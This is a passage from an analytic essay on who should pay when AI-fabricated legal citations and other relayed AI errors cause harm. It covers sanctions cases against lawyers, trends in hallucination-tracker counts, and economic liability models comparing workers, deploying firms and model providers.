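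None of these duties depends on whether the lawyer used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the cases had come from. The court's approach is sensible, because people can now relay an AI error without choosing to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

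### Who paid

Courts have divided the penalties in very different ways:

| Case | Lawyers and staff | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Two lawyers shared a $5,000 penalty with their firm | Shared the penalty |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | No penalty | Two firms paid about $31,000 |
| *Garner v. Kadince* (Utah, 2025) | The clerk lost the job and the supervising lawyer had to pay | No penalty |
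| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | The judge reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case | No penalty, but paid for a large review |
| Jackson Hospital bankruptcy (Alabama, 2025) | The judge reprimanded one lawyer, who had left the firm | No penalty, after paying over $55,000 |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (Delaware, 2026) | One lawyer paid $2,500 | No penalty |

In *Mata*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's attempt to end a personal injury claim, and a colleague signed the filing, which relied on at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court rulings on AI fabrications, reports that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly and severally on both lawyers and their firm,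 mainly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the error.

*Lacey* involved a large team from two prominent firms. One lawyer's AI-generated material ended up in a submission to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case. The special master asked about two citations, and the lawyers corrected those but left other errors. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, report that the special master made the firms pay but neither punished nor named the individuals. Their apologies had been sincere, and he saw no justice in "piling on them for their mistakes".

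Paying $31,000 is a minor expense for two large firms, while a public reprimand can damage a lawyer's reputation for years. The special master therefore put the cost on the parties best able to bear it, but he also left open which of the lawyers should have caught the error.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*: three lawyers and their firm

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives the fullest account of how such an error gets through a firm. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit when it filed two routine motions with five false citations in total. The prisoner's lawyers noticed them.

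The judge considered each lawyer separately:

- William Cranford drafted, signed and filed both motions. A partner's edits added the false citations, and he checked those edits for grammar and typing errors but did not look up the cases.
- Matthew Reeves, the partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support legal points that he already believed were right. He pasted them in without checking any, although he knew this broke the firm's policy.
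- William Lunsford led the practice group. His name was on both motions, but he had not read one of them and had only scanned the other, replying within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

The judge released two more lawyers whose names were on the motions. One was an associate who had only received copies of the drafts, and Cranford had added the other by mistake.

Only Reeves knew that the citations came from ChatGPT. Lunsford said that in his group, whoever added a citation was expected to make sure it was accurate, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior colleague's additions. Many workplaces divide work this way to avoid checking everything twice. In this case, it also meant that nobody else would check the citations after Reeves failed to.

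The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. They also had to give the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points, but the judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions. Disregarding luck in this way is fairer than dismissing only the helpline workers whose unchecked answers happened to cause a loss, as a manager might.

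Of the three, Cranford comes closest to being a worker in a moral crumple zone, since he trusted an edit from his supervisor. But he had access to a legal database, and the judge found that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. The judge also punished both of his superiors, so the blame did not fall only on Cranford, who made the filing.

The judge did not sanction Butler Snow itself, finding that the firm had acted reasonably. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers that AI output can look well researched and be wrong, and it required written permission and full checks for any use of such tools in research. After the error came to light, the firm checked the lawyers' other federal filings in Alabama and hired another firm to check them again.

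That finding supports sparing careful firms less than it seems to. The two motions concerned the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not apply to such motions. The judge therefore had to use the court's inherent power, which required something close to bad faith by the firm itself. In its response to the court, Butler Snow (2025) accepted that a firm must share responsibility under Rule 11 unless the circumstances are exceptional. If Reeves had put the same citations in a motion to dismiss the lawsuit, the firm would have had to show that its precautions were exceptional, not just that it had not acted in bad faith.

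Lunsford was responsible for approving requests to use ChatGPT for research, but he had never received one. The firm's general counsel conceded that it still needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even if it came from a senior lawyer. Such a rule would probably have prevented the error that the warning and the permission rule failed to stop.

The firm avoided a penalty but still bore a large cost. Twenty-eight outside lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. If each citation took ten minutes, the review took about 400 hours, or $200,000 at $500 an hour. At the same pace, checking the five false citations would have taken 50 minutes. The firm promised not to charge Alabama for any of this work.

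### Whether the sanctions fit the fault

Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think the order in *Johnson* was too harsh. They propose that judges rate four things as low, medium or high: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, how well the lawyers put things right, and the need to deter others. Disqualification and referral to a regulator would require high ratings. In *Johnson* the harm was small, the lawyers admitted the error promptly, and two of them did not know that anyone had used AI. Under this scheme the three lawyers would probably have received lighter penalties that differed from one another.

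The comparison with *Mata* supports Artigliere and Hamilton's view. The lawyers in *Mata* defended invented cases and shared a $5,000 penalty, while those in *Johnson* confessed within days and were removed from the case. Artigliere and Hamilton also cite *In re Martin*, decided the same month as *Johnson*, in which a bankruptcy judge responded to similar conduct with a $5,500 fine and compulsory training.

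The point about Cranford and Lunsford, who didn't know about the AI, is less convincing. A lawyer who signs a filing has to check its citations, whether they came from ChatGPT, an old brief or a colleague. But not knowing does make the two less culpable than Reeves, who ignored a specific warning, and the judge gave all three the same sanctions.

In the Jackson Hospital bankruptcy, Cassie Preston, a lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees, filed fabricated citations and kept defending the filings after the other side pointed out serious flaws. The firm at first denied using AI. Days before the hearing, it paid more than $55,000 of its opponents' legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). The judge reprimanded Preston, who had by then left the firm. He did not sanction Gordon Rees, though he ordered it to give its lawyers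 his opinion and the firm's new policies.

Preston said that someone other than the firm's associates had used the AI and that she had known about it. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* adds that she described personal and financial turmoil and had little experience in this kind of case. The judge accepted that these circumstances had contributed but not that they excused her. Her conduct after the challenge justifies much of the difference in treatment. Still, a firm can remove the harm to its opponents by paying them, and few individual lawyers could have paid $55,000 before a hearing.

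*Leiske v. Kidd* shows that an AI policy can help protect a firm from sanctions even when the lawyer at fault chaired its AI subcommittee. After learning that some quotations in his filing were invented, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, was not sanctioned.

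Candour seems to affect the penalty more consistently than anything else. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes two American appeals courts that said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. Lawyers therefore have good reason to confess early, although *Johnson* shows that doing so doesn't guarantee a mild sanction.

### Juniors, supervisors and borrowed names

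Judges tend to focus on whoever signed the filing or supervised the work, so blame doesn't always fall on the person closest to the mistake, such as the clerk or trainee who typed the question into the AI tool. Firms, however, punish the juniors.

In *Garner v. Kadince*, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to help prepare a petition to the Utah Court of Appeals, and the supervising lawyer filed it without checking the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees for the petition, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity, but he kept his licence. The court did not sanction the clerk, but the firm had already dismissed them. The firm reportedly had no AI policy at the time, so the clerk may have lost the job without breaking any rule on AI.

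Blaming a junior can also backfire. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered that his citations were false, did not tell the court and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. An intern blamed in an ordinary office might find it much harder to correct the story.

The High Court in *Ayinde* considered two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim. An earlier judge had ordered the trainee and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court thought her conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was junior and there were open questions about her supervision. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

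In the other case, the client had done the research with AI and the solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 cases they cited did not exist, and the court referred the solicitor to his regulator too. The judges added that guidance alone was not enough. The heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms would have to take practical steps, and courts would ask in future hearings whether they had.

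The Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK and R (Munir)*, another English case about supervision, also led to a referral. Charlotin lists one fabricated and four misrepresented cases in it.

Judges disagree more about lawyers who put their name on a filing they hardly saw. American courts often require an out-of-town lawyer to work with local counsel, who may receive the document shortly before the deadline. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them and none against local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

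A federal judge in Florida sanctioned local counsel in a similar position in 2025. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a judge in Wyoming even sanctioned lawyers who had never received a copy of the motions to review, because they could not delegate their duty to check. The lawyer who used the AI paid $3,000, and the others paid $1,000 each.

The Delaware result fits better with the idea that blame should match control, because a lawyer with a deadline in an hour has little time to check anything. The Wyoming result gives lawyers a stronger reason to refuse to sign until they have had time to check. Lawyers can usually refuse or ask the court for an extension, so the stricter Wyoming rule is less unfair to them than it would be to an employee with a six-minute limit.

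### Whether the model provider has ever paid

No court appears to have made a model provider pay for a fabricated citation. Rule 11 allows sanctions only against lawyers, law firms and parties to the case, and a provider is normally none of these. A sanctioned lawyer would have to sue the provider separately, under a contract that requires the customer to check the output. If the contract capped liability at a year's fees, a lawyer paying $30 a month could recover at most $360.

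The closest test is probably a lawsuit against OpenAI by the insurer Nippon Life's American subsidiary, which seeks to recover the cost of fighting ChatGPT-assisted filings. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* describes 44 motions and other papers in a single lawsuit, one of which cited a case that allegedly does not exist. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Its legal grounds include abuse of process and practising law without a licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026).

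In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that the insurer should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). Because the person who filed the papers was representing herself, OpenAI could not point to a lawyer who should have checked them. The case therefore tests a provider's own responsibility better than a claim by a sanctioned lawyer would.

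Courts have been no more forgiving when the tool was made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, a product of the legal database Westlaw. Vaquill AI quotes the appeals court as saying that the risk of errors remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

### Who files fabricated citations

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. The cases involved 129 firms and public bodies. Half (65) were lawyers practising alone, 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only 11 were larger firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Half of the 34 cases that identified the tool involved some version of ChatGPT.

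Most American law firms are small, and the analysis did not compare these shares with the shares of all court filings, so it does not show that small firms are more careless. Small firms may also have fewer people to check a draft, as Pfefferkorn suggests, and less money to settle with an opponent before a judge writes an opinion.

A lawyer practising alone is usually the worker, the supervisor and the deploying firm at once, so the court has little blame to divide. Cases like *Johnson*, in which several lawyers and a firm could each be at fault, are unusual.

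People who represent themselves account for even more of the problem. Pfefferkorn found 160 such American cases in the same data. By Vaquill AI's count in October 2026, 885 of 1,492 American entries (59%) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He provisionally attributes 64% to people or companies without a lawyer (including lawyers acting for themselves) and 18% to lawyers or their teams. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has no firm to share the blame with, and often has no legal database to check citations against.

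### What the count says about deterrence

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November. The database includes warnings and some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, so not every entry is a sanction. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 entries that recorded a payment of more than a dollar, the median payment was $3,000.

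The judge in *Johnson* used the growing number of cases to justify harsher penalties, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But the number of cases can rise even while lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers make 100,000 filings with AI's help in one year and 1 in 500 contains a fabricated citation, which gives 200 bad filings. If they make 400,000 the next year and only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the number of bad filings doubles to 400 although the error rate has halved.

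AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. More people are also looking for errors. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers have realised they can ask to be paid for time spent exposing fake citations. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500. Each large award gives other lawyers a reason to check their opponents' filings, which adds cases to the database even if nobody is filing more fabricated citations.

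The quarterly figures have recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, so the fall is weak evidence of deterrence.

Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds older cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But Bloomberg Law reported only 712 in the whole database at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, cases added since then have raised the count for earlier years by about a third. The third quarter would need only 16% more cases to match the second.

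Errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Catching a false description of a real case requires reading the case, not just searching for its name.

A better test would compare the change in error rates after a court announced a severe penalty with the change over the same period in similar courts that had not announced one. It would require checking a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged. It should also separate lawyers from people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of *Johnson*.

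Small fines could well be too weak to deter lawyers. The judge in *Johnson* wanted sanctions that would make this misuse of AI "unprofitable". Suppose checking the citations in a filing costs $150 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 fine by itself makes skipping the check unprofitable only if the chance of paying it is above 5%. If being removed from the case would lose the lawyer $60,000 in fees, a chance of removal above 0.25% is enough. This is a reason to expect severe sanctions to deter more, at least among lawyers who know about them, but the database cannot show whether they do.

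### How far lawyers resemble other workers

Lawyers have much more control over a relayed error than most workers, partly because they can refuse to sign a filing or ask for an extension. They also hold a personal licence that a regulator can suspend. A helpline employee certifies nothing and cannot ask a caller for more time, so the strict treatment of Cranford is a poor guide to what the employee deserves.

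Surveyors, auditors and doctors are closer to lawyers, since they often sign documents that other people will rely on. But no opponent reads every page of their work looking for mistakes, so their errors may stay hidden until someone loses money or gets hurt.

Junior legal staff have more in common with the helpline employee. The clerk in Utah and the paralegal in South Australia both lost their jobs, though neither had the final say over what reached the court. Judges explained at length why the supervising lawyer in Utah had to pay, but the firm did not have to give a court any reasons for dismissing the clerk.

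Police officers also write documents that courts rely on. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an officer who had Microsoft Copilot write a victim's personal statement and asked it to aim for the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The officer's employer imposed the personal consequence by removing the officer from frontline duty.

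## Which liability rule gives the right party a reason to check

Making someone pay for relayed errors compensates the victims, but it can also prevent errors. An insurer that expects to pay for wrong answers about garden walls has a reason to let its staff open the policy before they answer. This is the deterrence argument for liability:

1. A party that has to bear a loss will take care to avoid it, as long as the care costs less than the loss it prevents.
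2. This works only if the party knows about the risk, can do something about it and can pay.
3. So the law should put the loss on a party that meets those conditions.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that courts should ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and then act on that comparison. Courts would not have to make the comparison themselves, as they do under Hand's test. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents, placing responsibility on whoever can best "prevent, monitor, or control the relevant risk".

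### A year on the helpline

As in the example of the provider's liability cap, callers lose £500,000 a year if the insurer's staff relay 100,000 answers without checking them. Checks would cost money but prevent most of that loss.

| | No checks | Every answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | £0 | £120,000 |
| Callers' expected losses | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £500,000 | £220,000 |

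Checking saves £280,000 overall, so an insurer that bears the losses will pay for it. An insurer that can leave the losses with callers or employees saves £120,000 by not checking, and other people lose an extra £400,000.

### The worker

An employee who gives 10,000 of these answers a year without checking them passes on about 50 false ones, and 12 or 13 of those lead to a loss. The employee may hear about a loss months later or never, so they can't easily learn how often the assistant is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from monitoring a system over many tasks. A helpline employee can only correct single outputs.

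Checking all 10,000 answers would take 667 hours. The calls take 1,000 hours at six minutes each, so checking would add two thirds to the employee's time on the phone. Only the insurer can decide to allow the extra time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, because it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

Most employees also couldn't pay for the losses. Without checks, the employee's answers cause £50,000 of expected losses a year, while a full-time job at £18 an hour pays about £35,100 before tax. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause tend to take too little care, because they lose nothing more once the harm exceeds what they own.

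Suppose the employee has £4,000 in savings and has to compensate callers personally. Without checks, at least one caller will almost certainly lose money during the year, and the first loss will use up the savings. Checking every answer reduces the average number of losses from 12.5 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one is still about 92%, so checking hardly improves the employee's chance of keeping the money.

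Speed targets make this worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some tasks, rewarding those tasks more strongly can draw effort away from the rest. In a seven-hour shift, an employee who never checks can take 70 calls, while one who always checks can take 42. A supervisor can see that difference the same day, but will take far longer to notice that the employee who never checks causes a loss about once in 11 shifts, compared with once in 95 for the one who always does.

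A good theoretical reply is that the firm ends up paying anyway. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a firm has to reimburse employees for their expected liability for accidents, either afterwards or through higher wages. An employee who understood the risk would want an extra £50,000 a year to relay unchecked answers, but only £10,000 if the insurer allowed time for checks. Those checks would cost the insurer £12,000 per employee, so it would rather allow them and spend £22,000 than pay the £50,000.

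This reply assumes that employees know the error rate and can bargain over it. People applying for a helpline job are unlikely to ask how often the assistant misreads a policy, and the insurer may not have measured it. If applicants don't ask for higher wages to cover the risk, they bear it themselves and the insurer keeps the savings.

### The deploying firm

The insurer can estimate the risk fairly cheaply by auditing a sample of answers, and it can act on the result by changing the call limit or buying a different assistant. Together, these make it the cheapest cost avoider on the helpline. Most insurers could pay £4,000 claims, although a two-person brokerage with the same assistant might not survive many of them.

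The argument is weaker if few callers claim. Some will pay for the wall and never complain, and others will give up after a first refusal. Checks cost £120,000 and prevent £400,000 of losses, so they save the insurer money only if it would otherwise pay for more than 30% of those losses. Below that level, an insurer that is legally liable for every error still saves money by not checking.

An insurer that wants checks still has to get its employees to do them. Arlen and Kraakman point out that even when a firm is liable, its employees still have a reason to be careless if the firm cannot observe how careful they are, because being careful takes effort. The insurer would have to drop the six-minute target and probably also reward accuracy, for instance by scoring a random sample of each employee's calls.

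### The model provider

The provider can make its model more accurate, but it knows less than the insurer about the policies and what callers could lose. A large provider can pay damages, and insurance may help smaller ones do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that technology errors and omissions insurance might cover a developer sued for negligently building an AI agent.

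Two recent economic models differ on whether the provider should share the loss, largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers know.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate its AI is and what to charge for it. A user then decides whether to buy the AI and how much thought to put into the decision it advises on, and a bad decision can harm an outsider. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making the user pay for all the harm works best. The user will then pay more for an AI that causes fewer losses, so the manufacturer has a reason to build one.

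This no longer holds if the user overestimates the AI's accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana use that overestimate to model automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking. The user then thinks too little, and the manufacturer can profit from this overestimate by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Moving some liability to the manufacturer can improve both decisions, but doesn't always. In this model, the user works out what follows if the AI is right, rather than checking whether it is right, so the model fits a doctor choosing a treatment better than a helpline worker.

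*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a user who can pay to double-check an AI's recommendation, which catches a hallucination with some probability. Here users judge correctly on average, but they cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. If the user is liable, the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user has less reason to check.

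User liability is therefore better only if it gets people to check and checking is worthwhile. With the values that De Chiara and colleagues use for a graph, their formulas imply that a liable user checks if the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the user ignores the AI's encouragement to take a risk, and above it the user follows the AI without checking. As reliability rises, developer liability becomes the better rule at some point before it reaches 89%. Checks on the helpline stop being worthwhile when errors fall to about one in 667 answers, so this suggests that liability there should begin to move to the provider at a somewhat higher error rate.

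Whether buyers can see accuracy therefore matters a good deal. De Chiara and colleagues find that if they can, making the user liable leads to the right amount of both checking and investment. Real buyers have partial information about accuracy. An insurer can read published hallucination rates and audit its own assistant, so it knows much more than the uninformed buyers in the model, but a solicitor working alone probably doesn't.

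Both models also assume that everyone can pay, and both treat the user as one person who decides how carefully to check and then bears the loss. On the helpline, the employee types the question but the insurer sets the time limit, so the models' argument for user liability supports making the insurer liable. For users who can't pay, Obidzinski and Oytana cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, in which having the manufacturer cover the shortfall can be best.

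### Four rules compared

| Who pays the caller | Time for checks | Model quality | Decision to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | The firm saves £120,000 by allowing none | The firm has little reason to pay for accuracy | Too much use, because the firm keeps the savings and others bear the losses |
| The firm, with no recourse against the worker | The firm allows it while it prevents more loss than it costs | The firm will pay extra for accuracy it can measure | The firm weighs the savings against the losses |
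| The firm, with recourse only for gross negligence | Much the same, and workers have a stronger reason to follow clear instructions | Much the same | Much the same |
| The provider, regardless of fault | The firm saves £120,000 by allowing none, unless the provider charges more for unchecked answers | Strongest direct pressure on the provider | A higher price discourages uses that save little |

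If the firm pays for mistakes, it also has a reason to buy a better model. Suppose another assistant makes one mistake in 1,000 answers. Checking would no longer be worthwhile, and unchecked answers would cost £100,000 a year instead of the current total of £220,000. The insurer would pay up to £120,000 a year more for this assistant, or £1.20 per answer on top of the current 2p. If employees bore the losses, the insurer would gain almost nothing from the better model.

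The decision to use AI at all depends even more on who bears the losses. Suppose the insurer's old method also left callers with £100,000 of losses a year. Using the assistant with checks then costs society £122,000 more than the old method, before counting the time it saves. An insurer that bears the losses will use the assistant only if it saves about four minutes of staff time per call. An insurer that bears none of them has to cover only the 2p fee, so saving four seconds per call is enough.

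Recourse for gross negligence, which is roughly the German rule, wouldn't change the insurer's decision much. The insurer would need to shift more than 70% of the losses to employees before checks stopped being worth their cost, and few employees could pay that much. But the insurer might start calling ordinary lapses gross. If the staff handbook tells employees to check every answer, every unchecked answer looks like disobedience. A court could prevent this by refusing recourse whenever employees' targets left them no time to check.

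The case for making the provider pay regardless of fault is strongest where firms can't usefully check, as with diagnostic tools that find patterns no doctor can see. On the helpline, the provider would have to charge £5.02 per answer to cover losses from unchecked answers, but only £1.02 if the insurer checked every answer. Each check costs £1.20, so the insurer would pay £2.22 in total for a checked answer and would choose to check. But the provider would need to know whether the checks happened, because an insurer paying the lower price would be tempted to skip them.

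For the helpline, the firm therefore seems the best party to make liable, at least while checks are worth more than they cost, but that doesn't justify releasing the provider from all liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in preventing it. It points out that the person who approves the last step is exposed, while the designer of the faulty retrieval or memory layer is not. Letting the insurer recover from a provider that ignored a known fault would solve part of this problem, if the contract allowed it.

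### Why careful firms might deserve to pay less

Making a firm pay for every error can discourage it from looking for errors. Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which a firm that doesn't monitor its employees has five cases of misconduct, each with a one-in-five chance of detection. If the firm monitors its employees, there are three cases, but the chance of detecting each one rises to one in two. The firm can expect to pay one penalty without monitoring and one and a half with it, so it is better off not monitoring, however large the penalty is.

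They were writing mainly about deliberate wrongs such as securities fraud, but the same thing could happen on a helpline. Suppose the insurer considers recording calls and reviewing a sample. Employees would check more often, and the 125 losses a year would fall to 75. The recordings would also let callers prove what the employee told them, so a larger share of losses would lead to successful claims.

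| | No recordings | Recordings and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Losses a year | 125 | 75 |
| Chance that a loss leads to a successful claim | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Successful claims | 25 | 37.5 |
| Cost at £4,000 per claim | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Cost at £20,000 per claim without recordings and £8,000 with them | £500,000 | £300,000 |

At £4,000 per claim, the insurer saves £50,000 plus the cost of the equipment by not recording, even though recording would spare callers £200,000. Checking an answer before giving it doesn't have this drawback, because it prevents some losses without helping anyone prove the others. Arlen and Kraakman therefore think strict liability works well for prevention but badly for monitoring and reporting.

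Their solution is to charge careful firms less, but still a substantial amount. The last row of the table shows this, with the £4,000 loss divided by the chance of a successful claim. Each insurer, careful or careless, then pays for all the losses it causes, so recording becomes the cheaper choice. If careful firms paid nothing, they would have no reason to ask whether using the assistant was worth the remaining losses.

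Reducing what firms owe if they monitor also makes the monitoring more believable to employees. Employees often can't tell whether anyone listens to the recordings, and a firm can save money by announcing reviews and not doing them. If the firm must pay much more per claim when it can't show that the reviews took place, employees have more reason to expect them.

Ordinary compensation can't produce the figures in the last row, because a caller who lost £4,000 normally gets £4,000. Paying the caller £20,000 could attract weak claims and make callers less careful, a problem that Arlen and Kraakman mention but leave aside. A simpler rule would keep compensation at £4,000 for every firm and let good monitoring reduce only a regulator's fine or punitive damages, so callers of careful firms would still get their money back.

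### When a written policy becomes a shield

Krawiec's *Organizational Misconduct* describes American law on organisations as already a mixture of strict liability and negligence, with attention to firms' internal compliance structures. It is hard to reward such structures well, because a court can read a policy much more easily than it can find out whether anybody follows it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge spared a firm whose written rules had failed to stop the false citations.

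If the law excused the insurer whenever an employee had opened the policy document before answering, the insurer could tell staff to open the document and close it again. This would take ten seconds and cost 5p per answer. Over 100,000 answers, the insurer would spend £5,000 to avoid £500,000 of liability, and callers would lose as much as before.

The same problem appears in De Chiara and colleagues' model under a rule that makes the developer pay only if the user has checked. Users check more than is worthwhile, and in low-risk activities they may check only to shift liability to the developer. This is more likely when checks are worse at finding hallucinations, because a user who checked and found nothing has a stronger case for avoiding liability.

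Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that courts may set the wrong standard of care or misjudge whether a firm met it. They expect courts to have more trouble with precautions that depend on human effort than with lasting equipment such as a video camera. For a helpline, a court could fairly easily confirm that the assistant always displays the relevant clause, but would find it much harder to confirm that tired employees read it.

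Records of call length can help show whether workers follow a checking policy. If the insurer's policy requires a 4-minute check on every answer, the average call should last about ten minutes. If it still lasts six, hardly anyone can be following the policy, and it should count for very little in the insurer's favour. It might even count against the insurer, since it shows that managers knew checks were necessary. Courts could also ask how many errors the checks had caught. If one answer in 200 is false and checks catch 80% of those errors, a year of real checks should produce about 400 corrections.

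### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Based on their mock-juror experiment, Nguyen and colleagues proposed an exception for American states where each defendant normally pays only its own share. If two or more parties deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care and together caused a loss that cannot be divided between them, the victim could collect the whole recoverable amount from any of them. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for hazardous substances.

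The proposal responds to jurors who moved the AI's share of the fault to its user, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it. Suppose a freelancer answers the insurer's calls, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the freelancer and 40% on the insurer. If the freelancer has no money, a caller who lost £4,000 would collect £1,600 under proportionate liability and £4,000 under the proposed rule. The proposed rule would therefore give the insurer a reason to care whether its freelancers had time to check and whether they were insured.

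The rule would change less for an ordinary employee, because the employer usually has to pay the employee's share already. Nguyen and colleagues use "user" for whoever prompts the AI, which on the helpline is the employee, so the rule could also make some workers worse off. If the insurer went bankrupt, a caller could in principle demand the whole £4,000 from an employee who was 5% at fault, provided the employee owed the caller a duty. An exception for employees doing their ordinary work would avoid this and cost victims little, because most employees couldn't pay anyway.

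Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could burden small and medium-sized AI companies and slow innovation. They think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm justify these burdens. That may be right for a company that skipped basic tests, but a small software firm with 5% of the fault could still go bankrupt because a much larger culprit was insolvent. A threshold like Pennsylvania's 60% would limit this risk.

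Jurors might also invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Participants in the experiment rarely did this, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were dividing imaginary money.

The rule would not help victims whom jurors blame for their own loss. It also would not help when everyone took reasonable care, because it applies only to careless parties.

Contracts could also remove much of the pressure on model providers. A provider with an indemnity like OpenAI's could pass the caller's claim back to the insurer, so it would have little more reason than before to make the assistant accurate. The caller would still be better protected if the insurer went bankrupt.

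## What blame does to checking and to the reporting of errors

A liability rule makes people check AI output only if the risk of blame makes them more careful. In experiments, people who have to answer for their accuracy often check somewhat better. But employees who fear blame can also protect themselves by rejecting good answers, following the assistant because that is easy to defend, or keeping quiet about mistakes.

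### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias means following a machine without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag (omission errors) and to act on its wrong instructions (commission errors). An employee who relays a false answer without checking it makes a commission error.

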